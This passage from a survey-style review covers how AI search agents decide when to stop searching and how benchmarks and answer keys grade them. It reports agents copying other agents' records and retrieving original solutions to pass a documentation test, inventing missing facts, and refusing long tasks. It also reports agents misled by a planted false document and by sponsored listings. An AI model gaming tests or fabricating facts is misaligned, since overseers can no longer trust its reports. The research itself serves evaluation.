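An agent that answers after five useless results may be responding to those results, or it may answer around the sixth action regardless of what they contain. When a tool fails from the start, the number of useless results and the number of actions increase together, so both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues separated them by comparing decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one run, it judged all five useless. In another, it judged the second useful and the three after it useless. If the agent stops because useless results have piled up, it should be more likely to answer in the run with five in a row. The difference in probability is

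Δ = P(answer, when every result so far was useless) − P(answer, when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

An agent that stops by counting steps has a Δ of zero, while one that stops after a long run of useless results has a positive Δ. A negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that has found one useful result may have good reason to answer.

The four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all had a Δ slightly below zero, from −0.11 to −0.02. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each additional useless result separately from that of earlier useful ones. For the three smaller models, one more useless result lowered the probability of answering by one or two percentage points, although it should have raised that probability.

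### Telling the agent more

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the agents stop sensibly by changing their instructions:

- Permission to answer from memory barely affected two of the smaller models. The third, Qwen3-8B, began answering too early. When the tool recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.
- Stating the budget, with a count of remaining actions, made the three smaller models answer, but mostly on the last action allowed.
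- Stating the rule "stop after five useless results" worked only partly for two of the four open models. The other two answered early whatever they had seen.
- Showing an agent its own running count of useless results didn't make it stop because of them.

Reasoning before each action didn't solve the problem either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B stopped earlier but was no better at telling a broken tool from one that would recover. When the tool never worked, it answered from memory on 97% of questions, up from 11% with the mode off. But when the tool recovered after two failures, it still answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions.

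The intervention that worked took the decision to stop away from the agent. After five useless results in a row, the harness removed the search actions, so the agent could only answer. Δ rose to between +0.33 and +0.37 for the open models, but the rule guaranteed that increase. The more informative result is that average success across the six failure patterns also rose, by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

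Part of this gain came from making agents answer before their actions ran out. As a control, the researchers applied the same rule to random judgments that were "useless" as often as the real ones. The real judgments beat the random ones by only 1.1 to 2.9 points for the three smaller models. For Llama-3.1-8B, that margin is less than half of the 6.4-point gain over the unaided agent.

### Why equal success rates hid different stopping

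Stating the budget and enforcing the rule produced similar success rates for two of the smaller models, although the agents stopped for different reasons. The last two columns give the typical action on which they answered when the tool never worked:

| Model and condition | Average success | Δ | Answering action, limit of 8 | Answering action, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, budget stated | 31.2% | −0.10 | 8 | 16 |
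| Llama-3.1-8B, rule enforced | 32.8% | +0.37 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, budget stated | 46.4% | −0.20 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, rule enforced | 47.4% | +0.33 | 6 | 6 |

The success rates are close because the test did not penalise extra searches. When a tool never works, an agent that answers from memory on its eighth action has no more information than one that answers on its sixth, so both tend to give the same answer. A benchmark that reported only success would rate the two behaviours about equally.

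Zhang and colleagues showed the difference by doubling the limit. The agents that knew their budget waited until the sixteenth action and were no more successful. On a tool that never worked, Llama-3.1-8B made about nine more tool calls per question than it did under the enforced rule. With a penalty of 0.05 points per call, it would lose 0.46 points for those calls, more than its average score for a question. Applying the rule takes three to five extra calls to the model to ask for judgments. If an agent already states its opinion of each result as it reasons, the harness can read the judgment there with almost no extra computation.

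Doubling the budget is a useful test for research agents too. If an agent searches twice as long but finds the same answers, the budget probably determined when it stopped. If it finds more, it needed the extra searches.

The size of the effect may differ in real research. Each collection had only ten paragraphs, and most of the experiments used small models. The questions have single answers, some of which the models already knew, whereas an agent compiling a list usually can't fill the gaps from memory. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the study, was the only one whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

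The threshold of five also suited a tool that recovered after at most three failures. When the researchers had the tool recover after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points, because it forced an answer just before the search would have started to work.

A real agent can often try another source instead of answering. When Zhang and colleagues added a backup search tool, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B mostly switched to it quickly. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup for only 17% of questions, and its success rate fell to 5%.

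### Stopping on the first page

Agents can also make the opposite mistake. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop on simulated websites. An agent might be asked to find the laptop that is lightest and has the longest battery life among those under $1,000. Exactly one product in the catalogue is best on every preference. The task resembles a research question with a closed list of candidates, because the agent can be sure of its choice only after ruling out the alternatives.

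Each website has a neutral version and a version that uses common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, rankings that favour certain products and fees that appear late. Both versions have the same products and prices, and the sales techniques never favour the best product. On the hardest five tasks, the catalogue has 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the right product in 90% of runs on the neutral version. It failed in all 50 runs on the other version, each time stopping on page 1 and buying an acceptable product.

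If the pages are equal in size, page 1 holds about 24 products, or just over 1% of the catalogue. The 90% on the neutral site doesn't prove that the agent searched widely there, because a neutral ranking may place the best product early. Stopping after a few acceptable options can therefore work well under one ranking and fail under another.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of position by moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changing nothing else. Before the move, the agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. So prominence affected whether the agents bought the product after looking at it, as well as whether they looked at it at all.

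Li and colleagues found that more effort alone helped little. Instructing the agent to search broadly and verify before buying nearly doubled the number of steps, but the success rate on the hard tasks reached only 13.3%. Their harness reached 80.0% with slightly more steps. It has the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gives the agent a tool it can call before buying, to justify that its search is complete and check for missing facts. The tool alone raised the success rate to 66.7%, and the written requirements alone raised it to 6.7%. Each percentage comes from 15 runs, so the difference between 66.7% and 80.0% is two runs.

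The main tests used all eight sales techniques at once, so they are a stress test and don't estimate how often agents fail on real shopping sites. But sponsored placement alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success on a set of easier tasks from 100% to 63.3%. A web search engine also determines what an agent sees first, so a research agent that treats the first page of results as a fair sample of the web risks the same mistake.

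The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment kept searching when nothing they found looked like an answer, while the shopping agents stopped once they had an acceptable one. Both results fit the idea that agents stop when they have something to submit, regardless of what they have learned about what is left to find. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't test the idea directly.

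### Answering before checking

A false answer can also end a search. *DRNoise* (2026) has 100 tasks in which the agent must work out an answer from several records. One asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can find the answer, Brindle Components, by combining a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery logs. A second set of records leads to the same answer. All of these records are mixed in with the stored documents from BrowseComp-Plus.

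In the misleading version, the researchers add one document, a short trade review that names a different supplier, Orison Fabrication. The true records are all still there. Accuracy fell sharply for the four models that had done well without it:

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
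| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents also searched less. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and the share of tasks on which it found one complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. It found at least one true record on every task, so it usually had a reason to look further.

These figures are evidence of early stopping but can't measure it exactly. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 answered 81 of 100 tasks correctly in the run used for this analysis, although it had a complete set of records on only 45, so an incomplete set can be enough to answer. Also, on 10 of the 68 tasks where GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the false one, it had retrieved a complete set of records, so early stopping doesn't explain those failures.

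In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the original records at once, together with the false document, so that it didn't have to search. It answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly, compared with 12 when it had to search for itself. So the model could usually reject the false claim when it had the evidence, and most of its failures occurred only when it had to gather the evidence and decide when it had enough.

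A simple mathematical model in *DRNoise* illustrates why a larger budget might not help. Suppose an agent has seen the false claim and needs m more useful searches to refute it. Before each search, it stops and accepts the claim with probability s. If every search it does make brings it one step closer, it gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If an agent needs five more searches and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, it has a 67% chance of stopping before it finishes them. Raising the limit from ten searches to 100 doesn't change this figure, because the agent usually stops before it needs the extra searches. This is a constructed example, not an estimate for any real agent.

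Instructions helped more here than in the shopping experiment, but only when they were specific. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. Two versions that told the model to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64. Those two versions describe the exact trap the researchers had set, so they would probably help less against other kinds of misleading pages.

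### Two aids for deciding when to stop

Researchers have also built aids that track a search and advise the agent when to continue. One from 2026 estimates how useful each set of results is, and another from the same year relies mainly on how many of the documents are new.

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) uses a training aid that scores the usefulness of search results as a weighted average of how new they are and how much they help with the question. If the score stays low for several searches, the aid prompts the agent to stop. If the agent tries to answer while its searches are still productive and it isn't yet confident of the correct answer, the aid prompts it to search once more. This second prompt requires knowing the correct answer, which is possible because the aid operates only during training. The researchers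 gradually withdraw the aid, and the finished agent works without it.

The new agents were tested on seven sets of questions, most of which need only a few searches. They beat Search-R1, an earlier system trained to search using only the correctness of its final answers as feedback, by an average of 9.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter model.

Advice about stopping accounts for only part of this. The method also teaches the agent to read short extracts first and open the full text only when it looks useful. When the researchers removed the advice to stop or continue, the smaller model's average fell from 41.1% to 38.0%. When they instead removed the control over how much text the agent read, it fell to 36.4%.

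In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) instead guide agents as they work. To see when more searching stopped helping, the researchers first asked seven agents for a provisional answer after every step, without letting the request affect the main search. Most agents reached nearly their final accuracy after several steps and then kept searching. In one case, an agent had the answer at step 8 but didn't submit it until step 23. Other agents continued to improve, so a fixed early limit would have reduced their accuracy.

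At each step, the aid calculates the novelty of the results:

novelty = documents not returned by any earlier search / documents returned by this search

If a search returns five documents and the agent has seen four of them before, novelty is 0.2. The aid combines this with how different the latest query is from the previous one, whether the latest query is still on the subject, and sometimes how many parts of the question the agent has covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then decides whether the agent should continue, stop or try a substantially different query.

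On BrowseComp-Plus, the aid reduced searches by 14 per question on average and raised accuracy by about 3 points. Much of this came from Tongyi DeepResearch, which went from 77.8 searches to 33.6 and gained 10 points. On average, the other six agents made about nine fewer searches and gained about two points. One of them, AgentCPM-Report, had been stopping too early. With the aid, it made about four more searches and found 30.5% of the evidence, up from 18.6%, though its accuracy hardly changed.

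The gains from the two aids aren't comparable because Xiong and colleagues retrained small models and measured the improvement over another training method, whereas Soudani and colleagues added a second, capable model to existing agents. The aims differ too. Xiong and colleagues' smaller agent searched more as training progressed, while most of Soudani and colleagues' guided agents searched less on BrowseComp-Plus.

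Novelty was the most informative signal that Soudani and colleagues tested, but like other estimates of how much is missing, it can be misleading when similar queries keep returning the same pages. The option to try a different query is meant to address this but doesn't always work. On NeuCLIR, a collection with many relevant documents per question, the aid cut the searches of one agent, AgentCPM-Explore, from 25.5 to 12.5, but the share of relevant documents the agent found also fell, from 52.1% to 42.5%.

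## What records of agents' searches show about planning and coverage

A controlled experiment isolates only the cause that researchers chose to vary. The search record of an ordinary run can show where that run went wrong, if the grader knows what a good search would have contained.

If an agent misses the Japanese vaccine trial from the earlier example, a grader can use the record of its searches to check whether it searched for Japanese trials, whether any search returned a page that lists the trial, and what the agent had read when it answered. But the grader needs a list of the queries the question required to identify a missing one, and a standard for how much evidence is enough before saying that the agent answered too soon. Experts can apply such standards to a few hundred records, but for thousands, researchers have a language model label each step.

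### The share of necessary queries

Microsoft Research released LiveDRBench, a set of 100 research tasks, in August 2025. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) describe how they made many of the questions by reversing ones about what a paper reports on a material. The agent is given the material's measured properties and must find its name and the paper. Other tasks require finding a flight incident that fits a description or every animated film that meets several conditions.

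The benchmark scores an answer as a list of claims, each of which may have subclaims, such as its source. A wrong claim gets no credit, and a correct claim gets credit equal to the fraction of its subclaims that are correct. For example, if the answer key has five materials and an agent submits four, three of them may be correct but only two listed with the right paper. Precision is then 2/4 and recall is 2/5. The rule denies credit for an answer that the agent remembers but can't trace to a source. On the materials questions, OpenAI's Deep Research had an F1 of 0.735 for the papers and 0.504 for the materials, but only 0.314 when both had to be correct.

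Twenty of the tasks ask for complete lists, and an agent typically has to check between 80 and 140 candidates to find the 8 to 30 that qualify. OpenAI's agent had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.53 on these tasks. The products from Perplexity and Google also had lower recall than precision.

In slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Java and colleagues added an analysis of the search records. They counted how many of the necessary queries each system made, as well as its dependent queries (their measure of depth) and independent queries (their measure of breadth). The F1 scores below are averages over the eight task types. The figure for DeepResearcher, an open-source agent, comes from a third-party summary of *Characterizing Deep Research* on the website Paper Notes.

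| System | Necessary queries covered | Dependent queries | Independent queries | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0% | 34 | 64 | 0.555 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0% | 15 | 25 | 0.355 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8% | 39 | 24 | 0.263 |
| DeepResearcher | 53.4% | 5 | 5 | 0.075 |

The systems in the table are old, so their scores don't show how much of a question today's agents cover. The F1 scores of the three commercial products are the same as in the August 2025 paper, when Gemini Deep Research still ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer coverage scores measure something else. *DRBench Pro* (2026), for example, calculates breadth and depth from the agent's finished report, which can't show a query that the agent made and then ignored.

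The slides define the necessary queries as the minimal set required to discover and extract the requested information. They don't explain how that set was drawn up for each question. Java and colleagues built many questions backwards from a known document, so for those they would have had at least one route to the answer to work from. But a question can have several minimal sets. For example, if the set includes one query for a complete table, a grader has to decide whether an agent that looked up each entry separately covered that query.

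The records may also be incomplete. In the 2025 paper, Java and colleagues copied questions into the companies' chat windows by hand and analysed the reasoning summaries the products displayed. If a summary leaves out a query, a grader will assume the agent never made it.

### What the link between coverage and score leaves open

Java and colleagues conclude from the strong correlation between search breadth and F1 that breadth is the bottleneck for these systems. The four systems rank in the same order on both measures, but four is a very small sample, and the systems differ in their models, search engines and training as well as in how many queries they make. A better model might plan broader searches and also read the results more accurately, which would produce the correlation even if breadth contributed nothing.

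Coverage of the necessary queries follows F1 less closely. DeepResearcher covered slightly more of them than Perplexity's agent, with far fewer queries, but its F1 was about a fifth as high. It evidently ran many of the right queries but failed to get correct answers from the results.

Success can also raise coverage. An agent looking for a dataset and the findings in its paper can't search for those findings until it has identified the dataset. If it picks the wrong dataset, it will miss every later query on the list. Its coverage and score would both be low, even though a broader plan might not have helped. To measure the effect of coverage, researchers could take runs that missed necessary queries, have the same agent make those queries, and see how much its answers improved.

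An earlier analysis of 19 LiveDRBench questions also gives reason to doubt that more searching is enough. Perplexity's agent consulted more than 40 sources per question on average and had an F1 of 0.41, while OpenAI's consulted just over 20 and had an F1 of 0.55. OpenAI's agent followed more lines of inquiry and changed course more often, by GPT-4o's count from the records. Java and colleagues suggest that Gemini often stopped too early, since it used few sources and explored little. That is plausible, but a limit built into the product would leave the same record.

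### Whether the agent had enough evidence

SeekBench, from September 2025, grades the information agents had when they answered. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 190 search records with more than 1,800 steps in total. The experts marked each search as an initial query, a refinement, a follow-up or a repeat, and each piece of reasoning as a summary of findings, a plan or an assessment of what was still unknown. They dropped or merged labels they often disagreed on, reducing 12 kinds of label to eight.

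GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 records. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.81 and the model agreed with them at 0.73.

Search results count as good evidence if they are clear and sufficient. They are clear if they deal with one subject and don't, for example, mix up two films with the same title. They are sufficient if they probably contain the answer to the agent's search query. By this standard, an agent answers too early if it gives a final answer without ever having had good evidence.

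All six agents were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Researchers had trained four of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for attempts that end well. The questions came from seven existing sets, and most needed only one or a few facts.

| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 33.5% |
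| Untrained model, shown examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 36.0% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 36.0% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 38.3% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 39.8% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 39.3% |

Shao and colleagues report an early-answering rate of 35.3% for the four trained agents together. But in a separate analysis of when agents answered, they report that trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of records. They don't explain why this figure is more than twice as high. The safer finding is that every trained agent in the table answered without good evidence less often than the untrained model.

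The labels are related to accuracy. Trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. Some of that difference may come from question difficulty, since good pages and correct answers are both easier to find for easy questions.

However, SeekBench judges whether evidence is sufficient against the search query, which may cover only part of the question. It can therefore miss early stopping on questions with several steps. Suppose an agent has to find where a film's director was born. It searches for the director's name, gets a clear result, and then guesses the birthplace. SeekBench counts the search result as good evidence, so it doesn't count the guess as an early answer.

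The same definition distorts SeekBench's overall measure of stopping, in which an ideal agent answers whenever its evidence is good and never otherwise. By that rule, the agent should answer as soon as it has the director's name. If it sensibly goes on to look up the birthplace, its error score rises, so the score partly penalises agents for doing the right thing. The untrained and trained models had nearly the same score, at 0.329 and 0.309.

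### Stopping because the record is long

Another way to define enough evidence is to test whether someone could answer from it. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question and answer, a separate model tries to diagnose the patient from the conversation so far. A sharp rise in its success rate marks the point where the doctor has learned something decisive. This standard doesn't need a judge to rate the evidence, but it depends on how good the diagnosing model is.

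Liu and colleagues wanted to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to stop once it had enough information. They warn against only showing a model examples of good stopping. Conversations with enough information also tend to be long, so a model could learn to stop after many turns without learning to recognise the information it needs.

This appears to have happened to a version trained on ordinary examples. In three conversations that Liu and colleagues plotted, the trained version became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. The untrained model rarely stopped. On a separate set of skin conditions, both models did worse than a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions.

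The remedy was to train on pairs of nearly identical conversations. One contained the decisive exchange, and the other replaced it with a less useful question and answer. Because the two were the same length, the model could tell them apart only by their content. When Liu and colleagues tested models on 102 such conversations, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time, little better than guessing, while a version trained on pairs was right 84.9% of the time.

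The evidence that models stop because of conversation length comes from one small model and three plotted conversations, none of which involved web search. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with broken search tools, small agents' decisions to answer also depended little on whether their search results were useful. Search records alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of evidence, because the two usually grow together.

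### What went wrong in failed table searches

ByteDance's researchers took a less formal approach to WideSearch, their benchmark of large tables. Wong and colleagues read through the reasoning of agents by hand and sorted the faults they found:

- Agents split the question incompletely. One of the benchmark's questions asks for the entry requirements of civil engineering courses at the Ivy League and at eight Australian universities. If a plan leaves out a university, careful searching for the others won't fill its row.
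- After a search failed, agents often gave up on it without trying other keywords or broader criteria. They then answered from incomplete results or from memory.
- Agents misused evidence they had found, either by misreading a page or by taking a true fact from the wrong context, such as the requirements for a different course.
- When a search found nothing, some agents invented the missing facts.

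Simpler failures also ended some runs. Agents called tools incorrectly, filled their memory with repetitive steps, or refused the task because the table would be too long. Such a refusal is a decision to stop before searching, but it looks the same in the scores as a badly formatted table.

These faults include several possible causes of a missing item, and they need different repairs. But Wong and colleagues don't report how often each fault occurred, so developers can't tell from their analysis which repair would help most. One run can also contain several faults, as when an agent leaves out one university, fails to find another and misreads a third.

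In *DOGBENCH* (September 2026), Liu, Silva and colleagues give counts for newer models, though on a different task. They asked seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to update the user documentation of software projects. The agents worked in a stored copy of each project without web access, and the benchmark excluded tasks that needed outside information. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, agents missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, they edited the first suitable page they found and left other affected pages out of date. The second fault is similar to stopping early on a question that asks for a list, because the agent found one correct place and didn't look for the rest.

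### The dispute over grading the process

The main argument for grading search records is that they can show where an agent went wrong. ASearcher and Search-R1 had almost the same F1 in SeekBench, but ASearcher more often answered without good evidence, while Search-R1 more often had good evidence and gave no answer. A developer who saw only the F1 scores wouldn't know that the two agents needed opposite corrections.

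Records can also show that an agent got a correct answer without working it out. The DoGBench researchers audited an earlier version of their test, which allowed internet access, and found that agents had retrieved the original software change in 31% of runs. In another 6%, agents had copied from the records of other agents on the same computer. A grader who saw only the finished documentation could have mistaken these runs for good work.

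However, step labels can favor one way of searching when many are valid. SeekBench checks whether search results support each piece of an agent's reasoning, and finds that support is rarest for plans, at under 20% for every agent. But it instructs the model judge to mark a step as unsupported if it contains only planning and no factual claims. The judge must therefore mark "I'll look up the director next" as unsupported even if the plan is sensible, so the low scores partly reflect this rule.

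One of Shao and colleagues' examples shows how a grader can mistake care for a fault. An agent had to find who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on the British television channel Channel 5. Its first search returned a page saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001. The agent wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched again and eventually answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues call this a correct answer reached by an unsound process, because the agent already had the evidence. But Channel 5 only took over the programme in 2011, when Paddy Doherty won. The agent was right to check which series the question meant, but it settled on the wrong one.

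Grading only the outcome wouldn't have helped here, because the agent's answer matched the one Shao and colleagues considered correct. But outcome grading doesn't penalise an agent for taking an unfamiliar route, which is one reason Gupta and colleagues gave for scoring DeepSearchQA that way.

A compromise is to specify what an agent must establish and let it choose how. DoGBench grades each submission against requirements drawn from the software change, such as stating the order in which a program reads its settings, and gives no credit for resembling the text a person wrote. BrowseComp-Plus does something similar for searches by counting how many of the known evidence documents an agent retrieved, whatever queries it used. Counting documents works best in a fixed collection, because on the live web an agent may find the same fact on a page the graders never listed.

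Researchers can also test a diagnosis by changing the step thought to cause the problem. Shao and colleagues gave one agent's searches and results to another agent, which had to answer without searching further. The untrained model had an F1 score of 33.5% with its own searches. Search-R1 scored about 37% when it answered from those same searches, and 39.3% with its own. So roughly 60% of the gap between the two agents came from how the untrained model used what it had found, and the rest from what it had failed to find.

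## How complete and correct the answer keys are

Every score discussed so far, and most of the diagnoses drawn from search records, depend on an answer key. Someone made that key by searching for correct items until they decided that none were left. If they stopped too early, the scoring rules penalise any agent that searches more thoroughly.

Suppose a question has 12 correct answers, but the key contains only 10 of them. An agent that finds all 12 gets credit for 10, and the other two count as wrong, so its F1 is 2 × 10 / (12 + 10), or 0.909. An agent that stops at the key's 10 gets a perfect score. A third agent also finds 10 of the 12, but its list includes the two that the key lacks:

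| Agent's list | F1 against the key | F1 against the 12 true answers |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 answers in the key | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| All 12 answers | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| 8 answers in the key and the 2 it lacks | 0.800 | 0.909 |

The first and third agents' answers are equally complete. Their scores differ by 0.2 because the first agent happened to miss the same two answers as the person who wrote the key.

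Errors in an answer key can also look like specific faults in an agent. In DeepSearchQA, the agent with all 12 answers would be classed as giving extraneous answers, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as hedging or failing to recognise that the search was complete. If the key includes a wrong item, an agent that rightly leaves it out will seem to have missed something, and a reader may conclude that it stopped too early.

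If one answer key in ten were missing two of its 12 answers, an agent that made no mistakes would lose about 0.9 points of average F1. That hardly matters when agents score 60%, but the leading systems on DeepSearchQA are now only a point or two apart.

### Why careful searchers overrate their lists

In a classic study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested a search system that held about 40,000 documents for the defence in a lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and the searches continued until they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches hadn't returned and estimated that the lawyers had found only about 20% of the relevant documents.

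The lawyers had little reason to suspect this, because about 79% of the documents they did receive were relevant. Many of the missing ones used unexpected words, such as "event" or "difficulty" for the accident in the case. Modern search engines handle such differences much better, so the 20% figure can't be applied to people who write answer keys today. But they face the same problem, because search results seldom indicate what the queries missed.

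Experts can also misjudge individual facts. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists working without assistance correctly judged only 60.8% of checkable claims from their own fields. The researchers designed some of the claims to catch careless checking, so the result doesn't show how often experts normally err. It is still a good reason not to base a difficult key on one person's verdict.

In WideSearch, the benchmark of large tables, only four of the 20 tables that people completed alone and felt sure of matched the key. Wong and colleagues treat the other 16 as human failures, but they don't describe anyone checking the sources to see which was right, so some of the mismatches could be mistakes in the key.

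### What pooling finds and misses

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked with incomplete keys for decades. In 1992 the US standards agency NIST started TREC, an annual evaluation in which many teams run their systems on the same documents and questions. Nobody can read half a million documents for each of 50 questions, so the organisers merge the top-ranked documents from each system, often 100 per question, into a pool. People judge whether each document in the pool is relevant, and the scoring treats everything outside it as irrelevant.

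Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, estimated that these pools contained at best 50% to 70% of the relevant documents. He also tested whether the gaps made comparisons unfair. For each system, he removed from the key the relevant documents that only that system had contributed, then recalculated its score as if it had never taken part. The scores changed little, so an incomplete key could still give a fair ranking of the systems.

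Gaps do more harm when they follow a pattern. *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (Buckley and colleagues, 2007) reports that the pools for a collection of about a million news articles favoured documents that contained the words in the question's title. A new system that found relevant documents with different wording would get no credit for them, just as the third agent in the example gets no credit for its two extra answers.

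Developers of list benchmarks could also use pooling, by running many agents, merging their lists and having people check every item. They could then repeat Zobel's test by removing the items that only one agent found and measuring how far that agent's score falls. The agents would need to search in different ways, perhaps with different search engines or in different languages, because a pool can't contain an item that all of them miss.

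### Certifying that a list is complete

DeepSearchQA and WideSearch rely mainly on people repeating the research. If three people each had a 20% chance of missing an item, and their misses were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But their misses may not be independent, since the documents the lawyers missed were hard to find for a reason that would have affected other searchers too.

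For WideSearch, one annotator compiled each table, and several others repeated the search, revised the table and checked it against their own results. Wong and colleagues state that several people cross-checking one another can reach a success rate of nearly 100%, given enough time. That rate doesn't establish that the answer keys are correct, because much the same process produced the keys.

Answer keys are easier to certify when the set is closed. Jeong built Ko-WideSearch, the Korean table benchmark, from sets such as the nine low-cost airlines operating in Korea in June 2026. One agent compiled each list, and a second compiled it again from the question alone. Jeong kept the question only if the two lists agreed closely enough. Jeong also had the details looked up again and dropped any column whose values couldn't be confirmed, such as a volatile ranking. A Korean speaker reviewed a sample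 of the tables, but Jeong didn't formally study how well human reviewers agreed.

This filter probably makes the benchmark easier. Two agents are most likely to disagree about a set whose members are hard to find, so Jeong's process tends to reject those questions. That may help explain why agents found nearly all the rows in the remaining tables.

An official list, such as a league's own register of its teams, gives the best assurance that an answer key is complete. Someone writing a key from such a list doesn't need to judge when the search is complete, but neither does an agent that finds the list. The questions whose keys are easiest to certify therefore show the least about how agents decide when to stop.

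Experts can grade the answers agents submit to open questions. Lan, Henry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Table-as-Search* for 20 e-commerce tasks, such as finding merchants that meet strict criteria. For the details about each merchant, they report only precision, which doesn't require a complete answer key. For the merchants themselves, they report F1, which includes recall and so still depends on someone's judgment of how many merchants qualify.

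A benchmark can also leave its key open to correction. *DeepFact* proposes a procedure called Audit-then-Score, in which a label can change after an audited challenge. In the example above, the agent with all 12 answers would prompt a review of the two extra ones. If the reviewers accepted them, that agent's F1 would rise from 0.909 to 1, and the F1 of the agent with the original 10 would fall from 1 to 0.909.

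The maintainers would then have to rescore every earlier system, which they could do only if testers had kept those systems' answers. This method also reveals that an item is missing from the key only if some agent finds that item, because otherwise nobody challenges the key.

### What audits have found

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the answer keys for DeepSearchQA or WideSearch. The available error rates come from BrowseComp, whose questions each have a single answer. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, OpenAI removed about 21 of the original 1,287 questions (1.6%) because their answers were ambiguous or wrong.

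Chen and colleagues kept 830 of the remaining 1,266 questions when they built BrowseComp-Plus. They dropped most of the other 436 because they couldn't gather enough evidence, so the cuts don't show that a third of the answers were wrong. For 124 questions, OpenAI's o3 model gave no usable evidence. For another 137, the researchers couldn't retrieve at least one of the pages that o3 cited, sometimes because o3 had generated a nonexistent address. Student annotators checked the other 1,005 and rejected 175, mostly because they couldn't find enough evidence in a reasonable time.

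The students did find some real errors. One question asked about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. Chen and colleagues also removed 13 questions that had several valid answers or didn't make clear what form the answer should take. One asked for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but the story credited three.

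Errors remained even after this check. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions and confirmed errors in 10 (5%). Their software splits a question into its requirements, searches for evidence on each one, and labels it as supported, contradicted or not found. People then reviewed the questions where the expected answer failed a requirement or several different answers met all of them.

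The 5% is a minimum for those 200 questions, because nobody reviewed the ones the software didn't flag. The sample is also small, so allowing for chance, the rate of such errors across the benchmark could be about 2% to 9%.

Only some errors affect an agent's score. One of the 10 questions asked which animated film an article discusses. One clue was that the article's author had received a certain architecture medal, but the medal had gone to someone else with the same name. An agent could still identify the film from the other clues and get the mark. Another question asked which team an e-sports player had previously belonged to. The player had belonged to more than one, but the key accepted only Jin Air Green Wings, so an agent that correctly answered "Ever8 Winners" got no credit.

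BrowseComp's top score is now 93.3%, so questions that have several valid answers but only one in the answer key could account for a noticeable part of the remaining 6.7%. If so, a higher score might mean only that an agent had guessed which answer the question writer had in mind.

Lists provide more opportunities for error. If the key writers missed 1% of the items that belonged, and the misses were independent, 18% of 20-item keys would be incomplete. For DeepSearchQA, the high scores put a rough limit on the problem. Kimi K3 has a reported F1 of 95.0%, so all the differences between its lists and the keys lowered its score by only five points on average, whichever side was wrong. But the score isn't lowered when the agent and the key writer both missed an item, or both copied an error from the same page.

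### Errors by the model judge

A good key still needs a grader that applies it correctly. Exact text matching is too strict because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) tested agents with three search services and checked 300 results. Sixty-five answers matched the reference exactly, and a human reviewer found 11 more with the same meaning.

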